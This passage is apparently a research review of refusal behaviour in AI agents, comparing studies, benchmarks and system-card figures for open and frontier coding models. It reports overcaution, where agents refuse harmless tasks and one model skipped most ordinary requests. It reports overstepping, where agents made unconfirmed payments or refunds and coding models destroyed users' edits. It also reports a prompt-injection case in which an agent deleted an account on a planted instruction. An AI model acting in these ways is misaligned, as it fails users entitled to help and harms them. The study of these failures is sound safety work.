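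After two cycles, five open models with roughly 8 to 14 billion parameters refused 77–81% of harmful AgentHarm tasks, up from 16–23%. Their refusals of harmless tasks fell slightly, from 10–13% to 7–9%. These are the largest gains among the methods here with no visible drawback. The penalty that Yang and colleagues added to search training only returned their agents to their starting level.

The harmless tasks come from AgentDojo, a separate test built around prompt injection, so they don't show how the models treat harmless tasks that closely resemble the harmful ones. The AgentHarm test also seems to be small, since every rate that Yin and colleagues report on it for the Qwen3 models is a multiple of 1/32, which would fit a test of 32 tasks. Even with so few tasks, a rise from 16% to 81% is far too large to be chance.

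### A refusal the agent has to act on

An agent can refuse in its message and still make the harmful tool call. MOSAIC, the method introduced in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026), addresses this by giving the agent a refusal tool that ends the task and records a reason. At each step the agent plans, may write a separate safety check, and then calls an ordinary tool, calls the refusal tool or gives a final answer.

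They train this behaviour by reinforcement learning, using a judge model instead of labelled answers. The agent attempts each task four times, and the judge compares every pair of attempts. An attempt earns 1 point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie, so it can score from 0 to 3. The full reward is

*R = a + f − p*

where *a* is the score from the comparisons, *f* is a score of up to 2 for correct formatting, and *p* is a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens. Comparing attempts helps because a judge that only labels each one acceptable or unacceptable often gives all four the same label, and GRPO then has nothing to learn from.

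The judge is told to prefer an immediate refusal for harmful tasks and no refusal for harmless ones, but it doesn't always do so. In one published example, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy. The attempt that found and read a relevant file scored 2.5. An attempt that refused this harmless request scored 2.0, while two general answers scored 1.0 and 0.5. The refusal scored above the average of 1.5, so on this score alone, training would reinforce it along with the best answer.

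The table shows results on AgentHarm before and after training. The harm score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused (%) | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87 | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13 → 15 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86 → 89 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13 → 23 |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43 → 19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 98 → 98 | 0.02 → 0.03 | 34 → 39 |

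Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly refused more harmful tasks after training. The other models already refused at least 86% of them, probably because they had the same prompt and refusal tool before training. Phi-4 had also been refusing 43% of harmless tasks, and training made it refuse fewer of both harmful and harmless tasks. That tradeoff is reasonable for many uses, but training also made Phi-4 more vulnerable to prompt injection.

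Chance also has a large effect on how often a trained model refuses. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-7B training six more times with identical settings, and the resulting models refused between 75% and 94% of harmful tasks and between 8% and 31% of harmless ones. The runs with the highest and lowest refusal rates on harmful tasks also had the highest and lowest rates, respectively, on harmless tasks.

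The separate safety check seems to help Qwen2.5-7B. When trained without it, the model refused only 59% of harmful tasks, well below the range of the repeated runs. Its harm score of 0.12 was still within their range, because it carried out less of the harm in the tasks it accepted. After training, Qwen3-4B used the check in only 0.1% of its turns and reasoned about safety in its ordinary thinking instead, but it still refused 89% of harmful tasks.

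### Do GPT-4o and GPT-5 really never refuse?

Agarwal and colleagues also report that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful AgentHarm tasks when used as plain agents, but refused more than 90% of them when given the MOSAIC prompt and refusal tool. The zero for GPT-4o is hard to believe, because it refused 48.9% of the tasks in Andriushchenko and colleagues' original test.

The most likely explanation is that the two teams counted refusals differently. The original AgentHarm count included refusals in words. The plain agents in the MOSAIC study had no refusal tool, and the paper doesn't specify whether a refusal in words would count. If only calls to the tool counted, an agent without the tool would always score zero.

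The study's other figures support this explanation. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on the harmless versions of the tasks but only 0.31 on the harmful ones, and GPT-5 scored 0.68 and 0.11. If the two versions are about equally hard, these scores imply that GPT-4o attempted about 39% of the harmful tasks and GPT-5 about 16%. These estimates are rough because a model can also carry out a harmful task in a harmless way. In a different test, Nawal and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, which had no refusal tool, did not use its only tool on 56% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones.

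The harm scores are a fairer measure of what the MOSAIC prompt achieved. They fell from 0.31 to 0.07 for GPT-4o and from 0.11 to 0.06 for GPT-5. The prompt and the extra tool alone produced these drops, because the researchers couldn't train these models. But GPT-4o also refused 19% of the harmless tasks, and GPT-5 refused 24%. If a refused task scores zero, GPT-4o's overall score on harmless tasks fell from 0.80 to about 0.61, and GPT-5's from 0.68 to about 0.55.

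### Searching for a better opening

Hahm and colleagues restored refusal in their fine-tuned agents without retraining them. Starting every reply with "I can't" had also blocked many harmless tasks, so they searched for opening words that would affect mainly the harmful ones. They call this method PING.

A language model such as GPT-4o proposes five openings at a time. The researchers try each one on a few tasks and score it by adding the share of harmless tasks that the agent completes to the share of harmful tasks that it refuses. The best openings serve as examples for the next round. After 20 rounds, the researchers keep the opening with the highest score.

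On average, the chosen openings raised refusal by 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents, while success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 points. But the Llama coding agent still refused only 35.6% of risky requests, compared with 69.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests, raised these figures to 39.1% and 80.8%.

Where optimized text is placed can matter as much as its wording. The Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks when the text was at the start of its reply, but only 14.3% when text optimized in the same way was at the end of the user's request. The reply isn't always the better place, though. Adding text to the request, the only option for closed models, raised Gemini's refusal rate by 66 points.

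PING requires few resources and seems to work well on ordinary tasks, but its search used very few examples. For web agents, Hahm and colleagues chose the opening using seven harmful and seven harmless tasks. They measured PING's side effects mostly on everyday web and household tasks, which can't show whether an agent has started refusing legitimate work that sounds dangerous.

### Do refusals learned in chat reach the tools?

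Nawal and colleagues tested whether agents can learn to withhold harmful tool calls by training on ordinary written refusals, which would avoid expensive training on agent tasks. They trained each of seven small open models on 80 harmful requests answered with a short written refusal and 80 harmless requests answered normally. None of the training examples included tools.

The researchers then tested each model with their page-fetching tool on 296 different harmful requests. As a check, they also asked it to summarize the same pages. The table shows how often each model called the tool.

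| Model | Harmful requests, before → after (%) | Harmless requests, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 → 50.7 | 100.0 → 99.0 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5 → 29.7 | 99.7 → 94.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9 → 28.4 | 100.0 → 95.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 → 28.0 | 100.0 → 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 → 99.0 | 99.3 → 100.0 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 → 0.0 | 95.3 → 0.0 |

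In the first three models, harmful calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and harmless calls hardly changed. Refusals learned in conversation can therefore carry over to actions, even without examples of tool calls. The effect is only partial, since all three models still called the tool for at least 28% of harmful requests.

The other four runs are less encouraging. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also almost a fifth fewer harmless ones, so some of its improvement may come from a general reluctance to use the tool. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool entirely. A test with only harmful requests would have ranked these two broken models as the safest of the seven. Qwen failed in the opposite way, repeating the tokens that begin a tool call, and its rate of harmful calls rose to 99%.

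Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe and one random seed for every model, and they call the experiment a pilot. The recipe may have been too strong for the models that collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B's improvement is also uncertain. Repeated MOSAIC runs, which used a different method, differed in refusal rate by 19 points under identical settings, about as much as Llama improved. The falls in Hermes and Mistral-Nemo are much larger than that. The harmless test is also easy, because a model asked to summarize a page almost has to fetch it.

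### When refusal rises by accident

Training can unintentionally teach a model to refuse. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Qwen3-4B learned to refuse from templated refusals in 1,751 of the 15,001 public examples in its training data. It then answered 374 of 400 ordinary requests without calling the tool it needed.

Refusing these simple requests made the model less useful, because they were harmless. The training also made it act more rashly on requests that could cost the user money. On a simulated shopping site, it paid, cancelled an order or issued a refund without the required confirmation 37 times in 547 tasks, up from 7 times before training.

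The developers could easily have missed the problem, because the model succeeded 99.4% of the time on tasks like those in its training data and the refusals showed up only in an outside test. After the developers removed the templated refusals and limited other examples that began without a tool call, the model again used its tool on all 400 requests.

The repair also made the model less likely to decline requests it couldn't fulfill. The outside test includes 240 requests that none of the available tools can serve, where the right response is to call no tool. The original model declined 213 and the repaired one 180. Adding 1,500 examples of tools that looked relevant but couldn't do the job brought the figure back to 215. But the shopping agent then made 64 unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds, up from 24. Learning to decline for one reason evidently doesn't teach a model to hold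 back for another, so developers can learn little from a rise in refusals until they know what the model is refusing.

### Permissions instead of refusal

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that researchers shouldn't try to make agents refuse more. They say refusal suits a chatbot because the harm is in the text, and withholding the text prevents it. The harm in deleting an account, by contrast, depends on whether the user had authority to delete it and whether the instruction came from the user. A model can't reliably determine either fact from its input, so training can only teach it to recognize words that tend to accompany danger.

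Their alternative is least privilege, an old principle of computer security under which a program gets only the access its task requires. A separate program would check each proposed action against the user's permissions and the source of the instruction, then allow it, narrow it or ask a person. Li and Zhao judge an action by three conditions:

*S = C × R × B*

*C* is 1 if the action does what the user intended, *R* is 1 if it stays within the authority the user granted, and *B* is 1 if it doesn't carry out a malicious request or a planted instruction. Otherwise each is 0. A refusal rate can't measure *R*. If two agents complete the same legitimate task, one with access to a single folder and the other with access to the whole account, a refusal test would score them the same.

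The argument draws on earlier experiments with models trained to resist prompt injection. In one, the agent encountered a planted instruction to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by removing a particular user. The original model, without this training, refused. The trained model deleted the account. It complied with 78% of such attacks, which lacked the suspicious wording it had learned to detect. Trained models also failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model.

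Several of the results above fit this account. Kang and colleagues' examples of safe behaviour around hazards had little effect without the refusals. The shopping agent had learned to ask for confirmation when using office tools, but this habit didn't carry over well to tools it hadn't seen. Qwen2.5-7B made more harmful calls after refusal training, which agrees with Li and Zhao's claim that safety training can make a model less safe. In Hu and colleagues' coding tests, where something in the project makes a reasonable request dangerous, limiting what the agent may change would also be more useful than a refusal.

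The argument is much weaker when the user is the one who means harm. Agarwal and colleagues describe two AgentHarm tasks that use the same tools to make an image, turn it into a video and post it online. One asks for a nature video, and the other for a fake conversation between two politicians, to be posted as real. Permissions that allow the first also allow the second, and in both cases the instruction comes from the user. Li and Zhao's condition *B* counts obeying a malicious request as a failure, but the checks they propose wouldn't detect the fake video request, because that requires recognizing what the request is for.

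Specialized training can often make models refuse harmful requests they weren't trained on. Yin and colleagues' agents refused most harmful tasks held out of their training, and two of Nawal and colleagues' models made far fewer harmful tool calls for requests they hadn't seen. Li and Zhao could argue that a fake video is harmful content that happens to pass through a tool, and they leave open which protections belong inside the model for that reason. But an exception for harmful content would cover much of AgentHarm, including its harassment tasks and many of its fraud tasks.

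Their warning about superficial learning is still sound. Nawal and colleagues trained classifiers to flag harmful tool calls, using neutral requests as the harmless examples. The classifiers wrongly flagged 91% to 100% of harmless requests on the same dangerous topics, such as requests to check facts or explain how to stay safe. After the researchers added such requests to the training data, even a classifier given only the words of a request caught at least 98% of the harmful calls, with false alarms on 5% of harmless requests. A language model had written the added requests to a fixed pattern, so real ones would probably be harder to tell apart from harmful ones. The result still contradicts the claim that the text contains too little information, at least for openly malicious requests. Li and Zhao also suggest that permissions could justify removing safety training from the model, but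 this result makes that look unwise for any agent that strangers can use.

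## Why do closely related models refuse so differently?

Closely related models can refuse at different rates because their developers gave them different safety examples, rules and system prompts. Part of the apparent difference comes from filters, separate from the models, that block or redirect requests. Developers' own reports link a few differences to particular choices, but most related models differ in several ways at once, so it is seldom clear how much specialization contributed.

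### How OpenAI taught a coding model to refuse malware

In May 2025 OpenAI released Codex, a coding agent that runs on a model called codex-1. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), codex-1 is a version of the general model o3 that OpenAI trained further by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, partly so that it would keep running tests until they passed. One might expect this kind of training to weaken refusal.

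OpenAI already had policies and training data for refusing harmful requests in ChatGPT, and these carried over to coding tasks that involved the same harms. A model that had learned to refuse to give advice on making illegal drugs also refused to build a website to sell them. Malware needed separate treatment because legitimate programmers use many of the same techniques, such as when working on an operating system's kernel.

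OpenAI therefore wrote a more detailed policy on malware. It required the model to refuse certain high-risk requests, to give only background or defensive information in some cases, and to handle dual-use requests (which have both harmful and legitimate uses) without refusing or hedging too much. OpenAI then built an automated pipeline to generate training examples. Each example could include a prompt, code and a configured working environment, so the model practised on material that resembled an agent's real work. The team also added ambiguous and deliberately tricky cases.

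After this training, codex-1 refused 97% of requests in a large set of synthetic malware tasks and 98% in a smaller "golden set" written by OpenAI's policy experts. OpenAI didn't report how often o3 refused the same requests, so these rates don't show how much the training increased refusal. The synthetic set also included ambiguous and dual-use prompts, and OpenAI counted a higher refusal rate as better. Unless the score excluded those prompts, a model that refused everything would have scored best, even though OpenAI wanted to avoid blanket refusal.

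The reinforcement learning also rewarded codex-1 for admitting that it couldn't do a task, for instance because a file was missing. It went from admitting this in 15% of such cases to 85%. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks can therefore reward an agent for stopping, although the reason for stopping here was unrelated to harm. The search agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment never got such a reward.

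### Coding models and their general siblings

OpenAI ran its standard chat tests on the coding models and their general counterparts. The score is the share of a model's responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policies forbid, so a model can score well by refusing or answering safely.

codex-1 did slightly worse than o3. It scored between one and four percentage points lower in six of the 13 categories and the same in the other seven, all of which were at 100%. On StrongREJECT, a test with jailbreak prompts, it scored 98% and o3 scored 97%.

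The next two coding models did slightly better overall than their siblings. The table combines selected results from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) and *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). OpenAI changed some categories between the reports, so the figures are comparable only within each pair.

| Category | GPT-5 thinking (%) | GPT-5-Codex (%) | GPT-5.1 thinking (%) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (%) |
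|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime (for GPT-5.1, illicit requests) | 79.0 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Violent crime | 91.2 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 95.4 |
| Harassment | 75.5 | 71.9 | 74.7 | 82.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 95.8 | 94.5 | 90.1 | 97.0 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 95.5 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| Mental health | not tested | not tested | 68.4 | 51.9 |

GPT-5-Codex scored higher than GPT-5 thinking in seven of 11 categories and lower in the other four, and averaged 1.4 points higher. OpenAI attributes the lower scores to noise, which is plausible, but noise could equally explain some of the higher ones. OpenAI also states that GPT-5-Codex beat o3 on all these baseline tests, but o3 scored higher on sexual content involving minors, with 95.7% to GPT-5-Codex's 94.5%.

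GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored higher than its sibling model in ten of 13 categories, tied in two and scored lower only on mental health. Its average was about three points higher. OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an updated version of its underlying reasoning model, so the two models may not share a starting point, which makes the comparison less exact.

These results suggest that training a frontier model to write code doesn't have to make it less safe in conversation, at least when the developer includes safety data. They don't show how the same models behave with tools. OpenAI doubts that chat tests reflect the real risks of a coding model, and Rodríguez and colleagues found that models with nearly equal refusal rates in chat could differ enormously once they had tools.

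The malware tests are closer to the models' actual work, but for three generations OpenAI reported them only for coding models. GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both refused every request in the golden set, and the other coding model scored 98%. With scores this high, the set can no longer show whether one model is more reliable than another.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) includes a general-purpose sibling, GPT-5.2-Thinking, in the malware results for the first time. By then OpenAI was training both this model and GPT-5.2-Codex to help as much as possible with security education while refusing practical help with malware, credential theft and linked exploits. It tested how often each model followed this policy on requests that weren't in the training data. GPT-5.2-Codex did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Thinking but better than the older GPT-5.1 Thinking. It had also become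 slightly less helpful with high-risk dual-use requests.

This is the most informative comparison in OpenAI's coding line because the two models belong to the same generation and were tested in the relevant domain. It suggests that coding specialization slightly reduced compliance even with safety training. The difference was smaller than the improvement from one generation to the next.

### Claude models in a coding harness

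Anthropic tests successive Claude models in Claude Code, its coding harness, on malicious requests and on harmless or dual-use ones. Most of these models are general-purpose, so the results show how refusal changes between versions within a family when each works as a coding agent.

*Claude Code*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of malicious requests and succeeded on 92.75% of the dual-use and harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94% and succeeded on 97.47%. Only Sonnet 4.6 had an extra "FileTool reminder" in its input, so the two results can't show what the reminder does. If the reminder was meant to make the model more careful, Mythos Preview's higher refusal rate on malicious requests is even more notable.

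Mythos Preview was more cautious than Sonnet 4.6, but it also seems to have been better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones. Given 100 of each, Mythos Preview would carry out about 3 malicious requests and fail on about 7 legitimate ones, for roughly 11 errors in all. Sonnet 4.6 would carry out about 19 and fail on about 3, for roughly 22 errors. But Sonnet 4.6 would make fewer errors if malicious requests were rare. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were malicious, Mythos Preview would carry out about 3 of them and fail on 718 legitimate requests, while Sonnet 4.6 would carry out 19 and fail on 250. Ordinary programming requests are probably easier to recognize as harmless than the tasks in this test, so both models would fail on fewer of them in practice.

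Sonnet 5 moved in the same direction as Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that it refused malicious requests in Claude Code more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. In cybersecurity conversations, Sonnet 5 tended to ask what a program was for before helping, whereas Sonnet 4.6 more often helped step by step until something clearly harmful came up. Asking early could explain both changes, because it catches more misuse but probably also stops more people who have good reasons for their requests.

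Later models didn't all become stricter. Anthropic places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, and describes Mythos 5.1's refusal of malicious coding requests as comparable to that of other recent Claude models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model helped with dual-use and harmless security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic measured this without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

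The change barely showed in Anthropic's standard conversational tests, where Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs.

### One base model, two ways of teaching it to follow instructions

Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct start from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but different developers trained them to follow instructions. Nawal and colleagues gave both models the same harness, web pages and requests. Hermes-3 called the page-fetching tool on 84.5% of harmful requests and Llama on 70.3%. Both called it on nearly every harmless request, so a general tendency to use tools more often doesn't by itself explain the gap.

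The models also differed in what they did after the call. After fetching the page, Hermes-3 gave a harmful answer 76.8% of the time and Llama 60.1%. Overall, Hermes-3 gave harmful answers in 69.6% of cases, including a few where it hadn't fetched anything, compared with 42.2% for Llama.

Hermes-3 called the tool more often than Llama and was also more likely to give a harmful answer after a call. If Llama had matched only Hermes-3's rate of tool calls, harmful answers after a call would have risen from 42.2% to 50.8% of requests. If it had matched only Hermes-3's rate of harmful answers once the tool was called, they would have risen to 54.0%. Slightly more of the difference therefore arose after the call, and looking only at tool calls would have missed that part.

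The most likely cause is that the developers of the Hermes models deliberately trained them to follow instructions without moral objections, as Al-Kaswan and colleagues noted. Llama's decisions also depended more than Hermes-3's on what the request asked for. In the part of the study that varied the wording, a harmful operation in the request lowered Llama's rate of tool calls by 19.2 percentage points and Hermes-3's by only 10.9.

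A model that rarely refuses isn't necessarily harder to teach to refuse. Hermes-3's willingness to make harmful calls was easy to change. After the same brief training on written refusals, it made fewer harmful calls than Llama, though each model had only one training run.

Hermes-3 is a general model, so this pair tests a developer's whole approach to instruction tuning, not specialization. It still shows that two developers can start with identical parameters and end with very different agents.

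### The instructions around the model

System prompts can change refusal without further training. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, a safety warning, a more restrictive tool description or both cut harmful tool calls by an average of 14.2 points in six models, which happens to equal the gap between Hermes-3 and Llama. With both measures, the models still called the tool on 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

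Anthropic's chat tests give a larger and cleaner comparison because the company ran the same models with and without the system prompt for claude.ai, its consumer service. The first two columns of figures show the share of harmful requests for which the model gave no harmful help, and the last two show how often it refused sensitive but legitimate requests.

| Model | Safe responses, no prompt (%) | Safe responses, claude.ai prompt (%) | Over-refusal, no prompt (%) | Over-refusal, claude.ai prompt (%) |
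|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71 | 98.29 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65 | 99.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46 | 98.79 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 | 98.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Sonnet 5 was the least safe of the four models without a system prompt and the safest with it. The prompt cut its rate of harmful responses by about three quarters, from 3.35% to 0.80%, but cut Sonnet 4.6's by only a quarter. A tester comparing these two models would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which is safer, depending on whether the test included the prompt.

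The prompt increased over-refusal in all four models, and it didn't always help. In longer conversations about child safety, it raised Sonnet 5's share of appropriate responses from 88% to 96%, but Sonnet 4.6's share was lower with the prompt (85%) than without it (92%). Anthropic found that it helped Opus 5 in both single exchanges and longer conversations.

These tests cover conversation, but a coding harness adds its own instructions, which can change how a model responds. Anthropic noticed that Sonnet 5 sometimes gave unwanted help with technical tasks related to child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, in cases where the request might have had a legitimate purpose. The Claude Code and Claude Cowork harnesses largely corrected this.

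### Refusals that come from outside the model

Many companies also run classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests and block them or send them to another model. To the user, the result can look just like a refusal.

OpenAI has used both refusal training and safeguards outside the model for its coding line. The first Codex had one monitor for malware requests and another for other forbidden tasks. OpenAI also cut off codex-1's internet access while the model was working, so it couldn't have carried out an online attack even if it had failed to refuse. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and uses classifiers to send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity.

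With rerouting, the refusal rate that users experience is

*R = (1 − b) × r₁ + b × r₂*

where *b* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier reroutes, *r₁* is the main model's refusal rate on the requests that reach it, and *r₂* is the fallback model's refusal rate on the rest. Suppose the classifier reroutes half of the harmful requests, the main model refuses 60% of those it receives, and the fallback model refuses 80%. Users would see a refusal rate of 70%, which describes neither model.

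The classifier can also affect users differently when they make the same request. OpenAI lets affected users regain full access to GPT-5.3-Codex if they join a programme for trusted security work, usually by verifying their identity. Security researchers who need more can ask to join an invitation-only programme with more capable or more permissive models. A more permissive model might refuse less because OpenAI trained it differently, put fewer filters around it, or both. Either way, a lower refusal rate for approved defenders is deliberate, not a sign that refusal has eroded.

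Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but that Mythos 5, which only selected organizations can use, has some safeguards lifted. Fable 5's safeguards pass certain queries to Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the arrangement continued with those versions.

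In Anthropic's chat tests without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave safe responses to 96.94% of harmful requests and Mythos 5 to 97.09%. The difference is within the margin of error, as expected, because they are the same model.

Outside testers who used Fable 5 with its safeguards got very different results from Anthropic's. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, and that Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's over-refusal rate was 0.01%. Anthropic used different questions, but that alone can't explain so large a gap, and the classifiers almost certainly account for most of it.

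Safeguards can affect scores on tests of ability just as strongly. Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the known software vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a public test, with all safeguards off, but scored zero with Anthropic's default safeguards on.

Classifiers also tend to become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) says that Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet model to launch with cyber safeguards and fallbacks like those on the company's strongest models, because its cyber abilities were comparable to those of Opus 5. A user who moved from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 might therefore have more security work blocked, even if the model itself had become more willing to do it. Classifiers might also help explain Opus 5.5's results in Claude Code, since a developer that relies on them to stop the most dangerous requests can make the model itself more permissive.

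### Which training choices matter most?

One well-supported explanation is that some models are trained on safety data from their own specialist domain, though the evidence comes mainly from research on smaller models. Kang and colleagues made their computer-use agent much safer by training it on just a few dozen refusals. OpenAI's malware results are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because they don't include scores for o3. The format of the data probably matters too. OpenAI generated whole working environments for codex-1, and Anthropic later reduced misconduct by adding tool descriptions to existing safety conversations.

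The written policy also affects refusal rates, because it sets what the model should refuse. Two models could each follow their own policy perfectly and still refuse at different rates. For example, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's safeguard classifiers for Opus 5 let users search source code for vulnerabilities but block penetration testing and writing exploits. Anthropic expected them to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Part of that difference comes from what Anthropic decided to permit, rather than from how well either system recognizes harm.

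Leaving attacks out of a model's training mostly affects what the model can do. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks. The model found vulnerabilities nearly as often as Mythos 5 but was considerably worse at turning them into working exploits. Leaving out this training could also protect refusal, since the model gets no practice in carrying out attacks, but a test of exploit skill doesn't measure refusal.

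Lack of skill, rather than refusal, also seems to explain why Sonnet 5, with its safeguards off, produced no complete exploit in 250 attempts against known flaws in the Firefox browser. It had instructions and crashes to work from, and made partial progress 33 times.

The effect of the order and amount of agent training is the hardest to judge from these reports. OpenAI describes the tasks and safety data for its coding models, but not how much of each it used or in what order. When GPT-5-Codex scores about the same as GPT-5 thinking, coding training may have left refusal unchanged, or it may have weakened refusal and safety data may have restored it.

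OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to try to destroy data when they encountered changes the user had made while they were working. During reinforcement learning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The model avoided destructive actions 75% of the time, up from 70% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 66% for GPT-5-Codex. This supports the view that what agent training rewards matters more than the amount of training, although avoiding an accident isn't the same as refusing a harmful request.

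### What would a fair comparison need?

To isolate the effect of one training choice, a developer would start with a single model, change only that choice, and test every version in the same harness with the same system prompt and requests. The developer would also have to turn off any outside classifiers or measure their effect separately. The published model pairs meet these conditions to different degrees.

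| Pair | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5 thinking | Model generation, chat tests | Coding training and malware training |
| GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2-Thinking | Model generation, cyber policy test | Coding training, and possibly the amount of safety data |
| Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Base model, harness, requests | All instruction and safety training |
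| Sonnet 5 with and without the claude.ai prompt | Model, requests | System prompt |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Model | Outside safeguards |

The last two pairs are the cleanest comparisons, but neither involves a difference in training. Of the pairs that do, GPT-5.2-Codex and its sibling are the most relevant to specialization. Hahm and colleagues' before-and-after experiments were better controlled, but they used older and mostly small models.

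Comparing four versions of one model would answer the question properly: the original, one with coding training, one with malware-refusal training, and one with both. As a hypothetical example, suppose these refused 90%, 70%, 97% and 96% of malware requests, respectively. Coding training would then lower refusal by 20 percentage points without malware-refusal training, but by only one point with it. A developer who published results only for the original and the version with both kinds of training would report a six-point gain, and readers would not know that coding training had reduced refusal.

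Researchers would also need to test each version on harmless tasks that resemble the harmful ones. They would need to train each version more than once, because Agarwal and colleagues found in repeated runs that chance alone can produce gaps much larger than a few points.

This would be expensive for a frontier model, but smaller steps would help. OpenAI could run o3 on the malware tests it wrote for codex-1. Anthropic already has a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, which it used to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Testing that version on the malicious requests in Claude Code would show how much of the released model's refusal comes from its safety training.
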